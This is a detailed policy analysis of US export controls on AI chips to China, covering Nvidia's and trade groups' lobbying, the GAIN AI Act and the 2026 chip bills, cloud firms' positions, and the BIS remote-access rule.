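The number in the first row is a rough estimate that assumes a price of $25,000 a chip. The table leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also compares chips by computing power alone, which probably overstates how useful the Chinese chips are, because their software is less developed. Even so, it shows why the approvals alarmed people who were not worried by the actual sales. According to Khawam, the full 900,000 would be enough to train models at least as good as the best American ones of March 2026.

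This matters most if computing power is the main constraint on Chinese AI. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls China's lack of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States. Some Chinese researchers agree. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, and cited the shortage of computing power as the main reason. A scientist who wants more chips has a reason to stress the shortage, but the number of chips Chinese companies tried to buy is also evidence of one.

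Beijing has also made it difficult for American sales to hurt Huawei. If companies must buy Chinese chips to import American ones, Huawei keeps its market whatever Washington does. American sales could take more business from Huawei once Chinese factories can meet demand, but by then Beijing would have even less reason to allow imports.

### Do controls help Huawei catch up?

Supporters of sales have a better argument about the long run. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to use Huawei's chips because Nvidia's were better. The controls pushed them to try Huawei's chips, report faults and adapt their software, and Huawei can learn a lot from such customers. On this view, the United States gains a few years from the controls but ends up with a stronger competitor. Sacks argued this when Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, gained market share.

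The effect is probably real, but its size is hard to judge because Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and the H200 even when Washington allowed them. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." If China plans to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them, selling them would do little to change that plan and would give Chinese AI developers more computing power in the meantime.

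Chinese state media argue that restrictions hurt Nvidia. After Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls, Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times that the company might restrict itself and "gradually lose its competitive edge". *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quoted the remark but also reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen 103 percent, so any loss of its edge has yet to show up in sales.

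How fast Huawei improves also depends on what it can buy with its revenue. Its suppliers need advanced manufacturing equipment to make more and better chips, and export controls limit their access to it. Extra money from Chinese customers helps Huawei less if its suppliers can't buy the best machines. That money would help more if Chinese toolmakers improved, or if companies in allied countries kept selling equipment to China.

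Flynn, who opposes writing chip limits into law, told the Senate that China is using allied countries' lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to make AI chips and to help develop more advanced machines of its own. Flynn wants the United States and its allies to agree on controls for such equipment. The industry's position makes some sense as a whole, since selling China chips while denying it the tools to make them could keep it dependent for longer. But equipment controls would also make a chip ban more effective, because China would find it harder to replace the chips it could no longer buy.

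### Do the bills make allies distrust American chips?

The industry also argues that if Congress required location checks on every exported AI chip, buyers outside China might suspect that the U.S. government could do more than locate the chips. In June 2026 Flynn told the Senate that a tracking mandate "would create the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American AI technology. Flynn called allies' concerns about American products unfounded but said Congress should avoid making them worse.

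The argument applies mainly to the Chip Security Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act's limits apply to China and a few other countries, so a buyer in Germany or Japan has little reason to worry about them. Roll Call reported that the Dutch government has objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML. That is a real diplomatic problem, but the Dutch are objecting to pressure on their own company, and they could do so even if they fully trusted Nvidia's chips.

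Flynn's main example is a European Union proposal to assess whether Europe depends too much on foreign cloud services, which Flynn attributes to fear of an American "kill switch". The example shows that the fear exists, but Europeans had it before Congress had passed any tracking law, and it concerned cloud services, which an American company can switch off remotely. The Chip Security Act could add to this fear, especially if people confuse location checks with remote control.

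Such fears have not yet visibly hurt Nvidia's results. Its sales for national AI projects, mostly through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in the year to July 2026, while the Chip Security Act was before Congress. The company also counted a record 35 new supercomputers in Europe that would use its chips. These figures are weak evidence that trust is intact, because a buyer with no good alternative may order the chips and still resent the conditions. Distrust would cost American companies more once other suppliers can compete.

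The Qatar deal suggests that some governments will accept close supervision if they get enough chips in return. The Commerce Department described the deal's terms as similar to those of earlier deals in the region. Ongoing American monitoring of who uses a data center is more intrusive than a signal that shows Washington roughly where a chip is.

Flynn also warned that slow licensing, or even the fear of it, could lead customers to look elsewhere. This is plausible, since a company can't plan a data center around a license that may never come. But Congress could reduce the delays without giving up the controls. ITI itself supports a 90 percent increase in the BIS budget and several bills to speed up licensing.

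BIS has given allies more immediate reasons to worry than Congress has. Its November rule required licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it saw a high risk that chips would be diverted. The rule took effect the day it was published, three days after BIS announced it. BIS also said it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licensing requirements. If unpredictable American policy drives customers away, the BIS rule is a better example than a bill that would give Commerce a year to write its tracking rules.

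Flynn thinks statutory limits would make the problem worse. Like Issa, Flynn doubts Congress can keep up with chip technology, and warned that limits fixed for years would create uncertainty and weaken BIS. That is a good objection to a badly chosen numerical limit. But customers also face uncertainty when officials can change the rules in a few days, and a statute that limits sales only to named countries would reassure buyers everywhere else. ITI wants Congress to write the export program into law, so it does see the value of a statute for promoting exports.

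The November rule also exempts American companies from the new license requirement in those five countries if they meet reporting requirements. This makes it easier to keep chips out of Chinese hands, as does the decision to reserve two-thirds of Qatar's chips for American-run data centers. But American control of a whole data center could also feed the fear of a kill switch. Nvidia told investors in August that countries will give land and power to a regional cloud company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler", meaning a giant cloud firm. An ally that cares about its independence may find an American-run data center harder to accept than a location check on chips it owns.

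## How have Nvidia and the technology trade groups lobbied?

Nvidia has argued for selling AI chips to China more persistently than any other company. It reports how much it earns from customers headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong. The full-year figures come from its annual report, as reproduced by edgar.tools, and the half-year figure comes from Nvidia (2026), published in August. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of 2025.

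| Fiscal year | Revenue from Chinese customers | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| 2027 (first half) | $12.4 billion | 7% |

China's share of Nvidia's sales fell partly because sales elsewhere grew faster, but controls on the H20 chip also clearly contributed. Nvidia took in about $9.7 billion from Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in April 2025. The government began requiring a license for the H20 near the end of that quarter, and revenue from Chinese customers fell to $4.0 billion in the next one. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and supplies it no longer needed.

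These totals overstate what a ban on AI chips for China would cost. They include gaming chips, as well as equipment that Chinese companies buy for data centers outside China. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia had $7.9 billion in revenue from Chinese customers, but its H200 shipments to China came to less than $900 million. It paid the 25 percent tariff on those chips itself because it could not pass the cost on to buyers.

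In its August 2026 guidance to investors, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China. It then sold $2.4 billion of H200s there before it stopped shipping them in November. The Blackwell ban in the December agreement would therefore not reduce Nvidia's current sales, but the company would lose the chance to sell Blackwell chips later in a market that Huang valued at $100 billion a year.

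Nvidia's chance to sell in China may be shrinking anyway. The research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's rises to about half (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

AMD has a similar interest. S&P Global (2025) reported that the 15 percent revenue deal of August 2025 also covered AMD's MI308, a counterpart to Nvidia's H20.

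### Three totals for Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025, according to *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories during first year*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. Companies with their own lobbyists must report their federal lobbying spending each quarter, and the total should include fees to outside firms.

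Nvidia spent about $5 million on lobbying in 2025, the figure Senator Banks has given. Press reports late that year put the total at about $3.5 million. Legis1, which tracks lobbying reports, gave $3.46 million, apparently for the first three quarters. Nvidia's fourth-quarter report, which was not due until January 2026, added about $1.5 million.

A third figure, nearly $10.5 million, is harder to explain. It comes from CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), which described a lobbying effort that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run. Teter has long sat on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, and CBS reported that he helped direct the SIA's lobbying. The total therefore probably includes money that Nvidia did not spend itself. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip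 Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, put Nvidia's own 2025 spending at $4.97 million and could not trace $3.7 million of the CBS total.

By the standards of the largest technology companies, Nvidia spends little. The comparisons below draw on Issue One, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*:

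| Period | Nvidia | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.64 million | OpenAI about $1.8 million |
| July to September 2025 | $1.9 million | Meta $5.8 million, Amazon $4.4 million, Google $3.6 million, Microsoft $2 million |
| All of 2025 | $4.95 million | Meta $26.3 million, Amazon $17.9 million, OpenAI $3.0 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million | Anthropic about $1.6 million, OpenAI about $1.0 million |
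| April to June 2026 | $1.25 million | Meta $6.0 million, Anthropic $2.0 million, OpenAI $1.2 million |

Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 22 percent more than in the second quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. POGO's total may include fees that outside firms reported separately.

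This spending does not strain Nvidia's budget. At its fiscal 2026 rate, the company takes in $4.95 million every 12 minutes. The amount it spends on lobbying may show how seriously it takes a threat in Congress, but it is a poor guide to how much it could spend.

The disclosures also don't separate chip exports from other subjects. For the first quarter of 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported a single total for lobbying on trade, energy, competition and labor, computing, and defense. It named specific legislation only under trade: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the fiscal 2027 NDAA. It did not have to state its position on these bills. On trade, its lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the White House science office.

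### Hired lobbyists and Huang's own access

Four of the five lobbyists in that disclosure had worked in government, some for Republicans and some for Democrats. Stewart Barber had worked in the White House and the US trade representative's office during Trump's first term. Zachary Isakowitz had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. David Shahoulian had been an assistant secretary of homeland security under Biden.

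Nvidia also hired outside firms. Two started work in August 2025. The Vogel Group (2025) reported $40,000 from Nvidia for the third quarter, and BGR Government Affairs (2026) reported $120,000 for the fourth. A third, Brownstein, registered ten lobbyists for Nvidia. According to Legis1, they included a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader and, apparently, Ed Royce, another former chair of House Foreign Affairs.

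BGR's team for Nvidia included two former senior aides to Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and a former chief of staff to Darin LaHood. Neither lawmaker took Nvidia's side. Wicker proposed the GAIN AI Act in an amendment a few weeks after Nvidia hired BGR, and his 2026 amendment contained all three of the current bills. LaHood spoke in favor of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Former aides can still help a client learn what is in a draft or which members are undecided, but the disclosures would not show this.

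They also leave out most of what Huang does. An employee generally has to register as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their time for the company. Neither Huang nor Teter was among the five people Nvidia listed as lobbyists in early 2026.

In April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club that cost $1 million a head. The White House then dropped a plan to restrict the H20, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). Within about a week, however, Nvidia disclosed that it would need an export license for the H20, which makes the dinner weaker evidence of Huang's influence than people often take it to be.

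Huang has kept in close contact with Trump since then. In December 2025 he met separately with Trump and with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* A photograph published by the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) shows Huang talking with Lutnick in the Oval Office on July 29, 2026, while Trump speaks about modernizing an airport. In September Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the state dinner for Xi.

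That month the two companies also asked the White House and senior Commerce officials to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the defense bill's chip provisions, according to a Politico report that Mills summarized. The administration was a likely ally because it had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act the year before.

Nvidia publicly argued that the GAIN AI Act was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. It also said the bill would restrict competition around the world, according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. By September 2026, Nvidia and AMD were mainly arguing, as Sacks had, that broad limits would speed up China's development of its own chips.

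Nvidia also set up a political action committee in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*. Such a committee collects voluntary donations, mainly from employees, and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Donations of that size are more likely to get the company's lobbyists into fundraisers than to decide a race.

### The trade associations' letters

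Nvidia belongs to the SIA, ITI and the technology group TechNet. NVIDIA's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) states that membership does not mean the company agrees with an association's positions. ITI describes its September 2025 letter as the collective view of its members. A company can therefore benefit from such a letter without defending everything in it.

On September 5, 2025, the SIA's president, Neuffer (2025), asked congressional leaders to leave the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense bill. Most of the letter is about how the bill would work in practice:

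- An exporter would have to certify that no American buyer wanted the chips, and a buyer could block a sale indefinitely just by expressing interest.
- The time it normally takes to make a chip to order might count as a backlog.
- Applicants would have to publish confidential information about prices and customers, which could raise antitrust problems.
- The bill would extend licensing to some chips that don't need a license now, including those for game consoles, and to more than 140 additional countries.

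If Neuffer read the bill correctly, it threatened far more of Nvidia's business than its sales to China. The objection that any buyer could hold up an export indefinitely is particularly good, because a competitor could have abused that power. Congress could have fixed most of these problems by requiring firm orders, protecting confidential information and narrowing the list of chips and countries, but the SIA wanted the whole provision removed.

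Neuffer also complained that the GAIN AI Act had skipped the normal committee process. That objection is weaker against the 2026 bills, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act and a version of the Chip Security Act before they went into the Senate's amendment.

Three days after the SIA's letter, ITI (2025) wrote to the same leaders about three bills. It called the GAIN AI Act "overly broad" and warned that the bill would further strain BIS, which already had too few resources. It asked Congress to narrow the Remote Access Security Act and acknowledged that a version by Senators McCormick and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, was an improvement. Instead of the Chip Security Act, it wanted Congress to support a study of location checks, as Trump's AI Action Plan had proposed.

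ITI's main objection to location checks was that Chinese companies could advertise their chips as "tracking-free." The risk is real, but it depends on foreign buyers trusting Chinese chips more than American ones. In June 2026 Flynn conceded that companies sometimes have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, so ITI objects only to a government requirement.

On September 3, 2026, ITI and allied groups wrote to congressional leaders again and asked them to keep the Chip Security Act out of the fiscal 2027 defense bill. According to Roll Call, they argued that the act would hurt diplomacy by "reinforcing the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted." They also objected to the MATCH Act on diplomatic grounds. Anthropic, which had broken with ITI over chips, did not support the letter.

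Their position on the MATCH Act is somewhat inconsistent with Flynn's call three months earlier for equipment controls shared with allies, which the bill also seeks. But the bill would impose American controls on allied companies if talks with the allies failed. ITI can reasonably say that this would anger allies, but it does not say what Washington should do if they keep refusing to adopt the controls.

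ITI wants to strengthen BIS instead. In 2025 it supported the administration's request for another $122 million for the bureau, but Flynn told the Senate that Congress had added only $44 million. More enforcement money would help BIS find smuggled chips, but it would not stop a president from approving sales that supporters of the bills oppose.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, gave priority to other parts of the defense bill. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated October 6, begins with military purchasing, intellectual property and cybersecurity. The first change the Chamber requests is removing limits on defense contractors' stock buybacks.

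### Did access and money get results?

Nvidia had its most successful year in Washington in 2025, when its lobbying budget grew almost eightfold. The Trump administration reversed its H20 restrictions that summer. In December, Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill, and Trump approved H200 sales. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes the industry's method as spending record amounts, visiting the White House and flattering the president.

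Spending alone is a poor explanation for Nvidia's lobbying results. Meta spent five times as much as Nvidia that year, and Nvidia's budget was tiny compared with what it stood to gain. Comparing Nvidia's spending with its results quarter by quarter would also show little about whether the spending worked, because a company lobbies hardest when a bill looks dangerous. High spending can therefore come before a defeat even if it was useful.

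Access probably mattered more, but it did not always get Nvidia what it wanted. The reprieve after the Mar-a-Lago dinner was brief, and in October 2025 Trump left Blackwell out of his talks with Xi, although Huang had wanted them to cover chip sales. In 2026 the Senate's amendment included all three chip bills despite Nvidia's connections in both parties.

Nvidia did best when the White House was on its side. Huang may have persuaded the White House, or officials such as Sacks may have wanted wider sales for their own reasons. The clearest evidence of Huang's personal influence is his account of bargaining with Trump over the government's share of H200 revenue. It shows that Huang helped set that share, but not that Trump would have refused the sales without Huang's involvement.

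Even successful lobbying in Washington could bring Nvidia few sales if Beijing discouraged purchases. After the reversal on the H20, Nvidia sold only about $60 million of the chips under the licenses it received in August 2025.

Companies disagree about chip export limits, and Anthropic has been outspending Nvidia on lobbying. Anthropic also lobbies on many other subjects, so its larger total doesn't mean that it spent more on export controls. Supporters of the bills can overstate the imbalance in money. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who signed the June 2026 letter in favor of the bills, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," though he was talking about AI regulation in general.

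The most specific claims about Nvidia's access to government concern Teter, its general counsel. Unnamed sources told CBS News that he spoke with officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Nvidia's policy requires the general counsel to approve its lobbying, so some contact is unsurprising. But the policy does not confirm how often Teter spoke with officials or what he asked them to do. Phone records and messages could show whether he was pressing for a change in the rules or handling routine questions about licenses.

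## Where do the cloud firms and AI developers stand?

Some of Nvidia's biggest customers sided against it in 2025. That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft in backing the GAIN AI Act and that the AI developer Anthropic also supported it, according to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*. Amazon and Microsoft are cloud firms, which buy AI chips in bulk and rent out the computing power. The bill would have given them first claim on chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China and made it easier for them to ship chips to their own data centers abroad.

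The three bills in the December 2026 agreement offer cloud firms less. Anthropic supports all three, but the large cloud firms do not seem to have taken public positions of their own.

### How the priority rule would have worked

The fullest version of the rule is in the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a standalone bill that Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced on November 6, 2025. It covered advanced chips for data centers. Before selling them to a Chinese company, the seller would have had to:

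1. publish a notice inviting American buyers to ask about the chips
2. wait at least 15 business days for requests
3. give preference to any American buyer who asked for some or all of the chips and took "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of asking
4. certify that it had no backlog of American orders for those chips, or for comparable ones made with much the same production lines or supplies
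5. certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog, or reducing production capacity for American buyers, over the next 12 months
6. certify that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms

Commerce would have had to deny any application that lacked these certifications. Making them would not have guaranteed a license.

Suppose a Chinese company wants 10,000 H200s. Nvidia publishes a notice, and an American startup asks for 4,000 of the chips and signs a contract two weeks later. The startup gets its 4,000, and Nvidia can apply to export the other 6,000. But if Nvidia is also late in filling an American university's order for 500 H200s, it has a backlog and can't export any of the 6,000 until it has dealt with that order.

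The backlog test was the stronger part of the rule because a single late order could have held up an export of any size. The right of first refusal would have reduced Nvidia's exports only by the number of chips that Americans bought.

Warren said that American customers should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", according to ExecutiveGov. The bill gave no official the power to rank the American customers themselves, so Nvidia would still have chosen among them and could have put Microsoft ahead of a small business or startup.

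The November text also addressed several of the Semiconductor Industry Association's objections to the first version, which appears in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). An order could now count toward a backlog only if it was documented with a quantity, price and delivery time and was late by normal commercial standards. Sellers could keep prices and customers' names confidential, and the license requirement applied only to buyers from countries of concern.

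The first version included a nonbinding statement of opinion, called a "sense of Congress", that Commerce should deny licenses for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The November bill left it out.

### The exemption for trusted firms

Unlike the first version, the November bill offered cloud firms a license exemption. An American company could apply to become a "trusted United States person". If approved, it could send advanced chips without the usual license to any country that was not a country of concern, as long as it kept ownership and control of the chips once they were running.

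The bill would have left the detailed standards to Commerce but required a trusted company to have measures to prevent theft and diversion of its chips. The company would also have had to undergo an annual audit or attest each year that it was following the rules. Owners based in countries of concern could have held no more than 10 percent of it, and it could have placed no more than half of its computing power outside the United States.

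Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favored this exemption, according to investingLive, because it would make their global operations easier and could give them an advantage over competitors. Cloud firms plan data centers years in advance and have to promise customers a date when computing power will be available, and license applications add a delay they can't control. The advantage would have been greatest over foreign cloud firms, which could not qualify as trusted under this bill, and over smaller American ones that could not easily afford the security and audits.

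The bill, usually described as a limit on exports, would have tightened limits on chip sales to China, but its exemption would have loosened them for another kind of export, in which an American company moves chips to a friendly country and keeps them. That is close to what the administration wants from its AI exports program, although Sacks and the White House opposed the bill.

### What the companies said in 2025

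Microsoft publicly supported the bill. Officials at Amazon's cloud unit told Senate staff that they also supported it, according to *Amazon, Microsoft back efforts to block Nvidia sales to China* (2025), which cites the Journal's interviews with congressional aides and others. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report, and Amazon declined to comment, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Meta and Google had not taken public positions, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*.

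It is unclear why Amazon kept its support private. It may not have wanted to quarrel openly with Nvidia, whose chips are scarce, but Microsoft also depended on Nvidia and made its support public.

Amazon and Google also compete with Nvidia, because both design their own AI chips. By December 2026 Amazon was negotiating for memory for Trainium4, the latest chip in its series, according to a headline on the site that published Faisal's report. Companies with their own chips can more easily accept limits on Nvidia's sales, and they might benefit from any memory or factory time that Nvidia gives up.

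The priority rule would not have applied to much of the cloud firms' own chip production. It exempted chips that a company designs and makes exclusively for internal use, so Google could have put its own chips in its own data centers without first offering them to others. The exemption would not have covered chips that Google or Amazon sold to other companies.

Google's silence fits its earlier views reasonably well. In March 2025, when companies were submitting ideas for the White House's AI Action Plan, Google objected to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule as a disproportionate burden. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic wanted that rule to be stricter for countries in its middle tier and wanted to stop sales of the H20 to China. Google had less reason than most cloud firms to want first claim on Nvidia's chips, since it already trained its Gemini models on its own chips. But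 the trusted-firm exemption could have helped its data centers abroad, so its interests were mixed.

### Were American buyers short of chips?

The priority rule would have mattered only while American buyers were waiting for chips. The bill's first version stated that demand "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans had to wait "many months, if not longer". Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about 12 months ahead in late 2024, as Cointelegraph reported. Supporters called the rule "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025).

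Nvidia replied, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." The company did not quite deny that American customers have to wait, since a chipmaker that sells everything it makes and keeps them waiting could still believe that its foreign sales aren't the cause.

Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, went further in July 2025, saying there were "more than enough chips" to meet the country's goals for about the next two years. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell quoted Kratsios and Nvidia in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Howell argued that the bill would solve "a problem that does not exist".

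Howell's better argument was that the bill had drifted from national security into protectionism, because it would ration even older chips that Chinese customers could otherwise buy. Filling American orders first doesn't make a dangerous chip safer in Chinese hands, and Congress needs an economic reason to restrict a harmless one. Supporters had such a reason, but it is a weaker justification than national security for overriding a company's choice of customers, and it depends on the shortage being real.

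Howell also warned that export paperwork could delay deliveries to Americans. This warning is less convincing because a sale inside the United States needs no export license, and the trusted-firm exemption would have removed paperwork for many American data centers abroad.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that electricity was becoming a tighter limit than chips. It quoted executives at the two cloud firms backing the bill. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October 2025 that the company had not really been short of chips over the past few years: "We were short the space or the power." A day later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "maybe the bottleneck is power", but added that it might move to chips at some point.

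These remarks make it hard to believe that Microsoft and Amazon mainly wanted the chips meant for China. A cloud firm without enough electricity can't do much with extra chips. The exemption for overseas data centers would have been more useful to them, because it would have helped them build where they could find space and power. But a university or startup that wanted a few hundred chips might have had plenty of electricity and still have been waiting for Nvidia to deliver them.

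Brookings also argued that the right of first refusal itself would hurt American sellers, because a Chinese company that might lose a deal at the last minute would offer less for the chips or put less effort into negotiating. It added that the notices could help foreign chipmakers compete for the business. The November text protected prices and customers' names, so rivals would have learned less than Brookings suggested, though they would still have known that chips were on offer. Brookings disclosed that its donors include Amazon and Microsoft, which both supported the bill it was arguing against.

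Kratsios's forecast looks wrong so far, since Nvidia still expects supply to limit its growth. But this does not show that sales to China are making American buyers wait. Nvidia has sold so few H200s there that sending them all to American buyers instead would hardly have shortened the wait.

The priority rule would have mattered much more if Chinese companies had bought all 3.4 million chips that sellers sought licenses for. The bill's supporters correctly predicted a shortage, but Chinese buyers have so far caused very little of it.

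### What the 2026 bills changed for cloud firms

The AI OVERWATCH Act does not require public notice or give American buyers a right of first refusal. They would have to rely on Commerce's certification that a sale would not reduce their supply. A company that disagreed could complain to Congress but could not claim the chips.

A ban on Blackwell sales to China wouldn't free many chips for Americans, because Nvidia already can't legally sell them there. The Chip Security Act would add checks on chips in cloud firms' overseas data centers. These checks should cost a large firm fairly little, because it already has to know where its chips are, but they could make some foreign customers nervous.

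Mast's June text kept the trusted-firm exemption with almost the same conditions. If the final text includes the exemption, cloud firms would keep the part of the GAIN AI Act that was probably most valuable to them.

Limits on remote access are the new cost to cloud firms. Chinese companies that can't import advanced chips can be good customers for a data center in Malaysia or Singapore, and a cloud firm earns nothing by turning them away. The AI OVERWATCH Act now includes language on renting chips remotely, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this first in its rule of November 16, 2026.

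The rule's license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies applies above 12 million units of aggregate TPP, the combined score of all the chips involved, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

A large AI data center can hold 100,000 chips or more, so renting even 1 percent of them to Chinese companies could cross the threshold. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days after the rule takes effect, until about mid-February 2027, to get a license.

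BIS now requires licenses to import advanced chips into Malaysia and four other countries, and the rule favors American cloud firms over local ones. A Malaysian firm needs a license to import the chips, while an American firm operating in Malaysia can import them without one if it files monthly reports. Both need permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

American cloud firms may therefore lose some Chinese business but find it easier to compete for customers elsewhere. In effect, BIS has given them part of the trusted-firm exemption by regulation, though it could withdraw that the same way. They now have less reason to lobby for the exemption or to fight the bill's remote access limits, which may add little to the limits they already face.

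Data centers planned around Chinese demand face the greatest risk. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. The rule has put projects that depend on Chinese AI companies in doubt, and investors and lenders have begun to reassess them. American chipmakers could also lose some orders unless other customers take the data center space.

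On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud firms that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to adopt software that can track their processors for US government audits, Faisal reported.

In June 2026 Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a gentler proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud firms voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give them "the legal clarity they need to do the right thing", as quoted in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Firms worried about legal trouble might welcome that. But a firm that reports a customer may lose that customer, so a voluntary system would probably work best with firms that are already careful. The act is not among the three bills in the December agreement.

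### Company positions and association positions

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia according to Axios, opposes all three 2026 bills. Its opposition does not show that Google or OpenAI has itself lobbied against them.

The known positions as of December 5, 2026:

| Company | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | The three bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Supported it publicly | No known public position |
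| Amazon | Supported it privately, according to the Journal | No known public position |
| Google | No public position | None known of its own; belongs to ITI, which opposes them |
| Meta | No public position | No known public position |
| Oracle | No known public position | No known public position |
| OpenAI | No known public position | None known of its own; belongs to ITI, which opposes them |
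| Anthropic | Supported it | Supports all three |

Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act but have been silent on the 2026 bills, which would give them less and could restrict more of their business. Neither their earlier support nor their silence shows whether they back the new bills. A company with reasons both to support and to oppose a bill may prefer to let an association speak, especially when it can negotiate quietly over a definition or an exemption.

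Oracle also rents out computing power, so the limits on remote access could affect it. OpenAI, by contrast, mainly uses chips to develop and run its own models. Like Anthropic, it competes with Chinese developers and could benefit if they had fewer chips, so the type of business alone can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have taken different public positions.

### Anthropic leaves ITI

In September 2026 Anthropic decided to leave ITI because of the group's campaign against the three bills. The week before, ITI had asked the House and Senate Armed Services committees to remove all three from the defense bill. Anthropic's decision suggests that it gave the chip bills unusual weight, since members often tolerate a trade association's positions on subjects they care less about, and a company that leaves loses its voice in the group's other lobbying.

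ITI did not dispute the reason. Its spokesperson said Anthropic was leaving because of "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" that the bills should not advance in the defense bill, and that members were "aligned" in believing the bills "undermine the American tech stack." ITI has not published a vote or a list of the members that wanted the letter, so it is unclear whether "consensus" meant active support or just a lack of objections.

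ITI also called the AI OVERWATCH Act's 18-month ban "an eternity". The industry does move quickly, and Nvidia will probably have newer chips on sale well before the ban ends. But a supporter could use the same fact to argue that the ban is too short, because it could lapse just as Blackwell chips started to seem old enough to export.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the bills. It sells access to AI models, not chips, so losing the Chinese chip market would cost it nothing directly. Export limits would also make it harder for Chinese developers to train competing models. Some of those developers offer their models as free downloads, which puts pressure on the prices Anthropic can charge.

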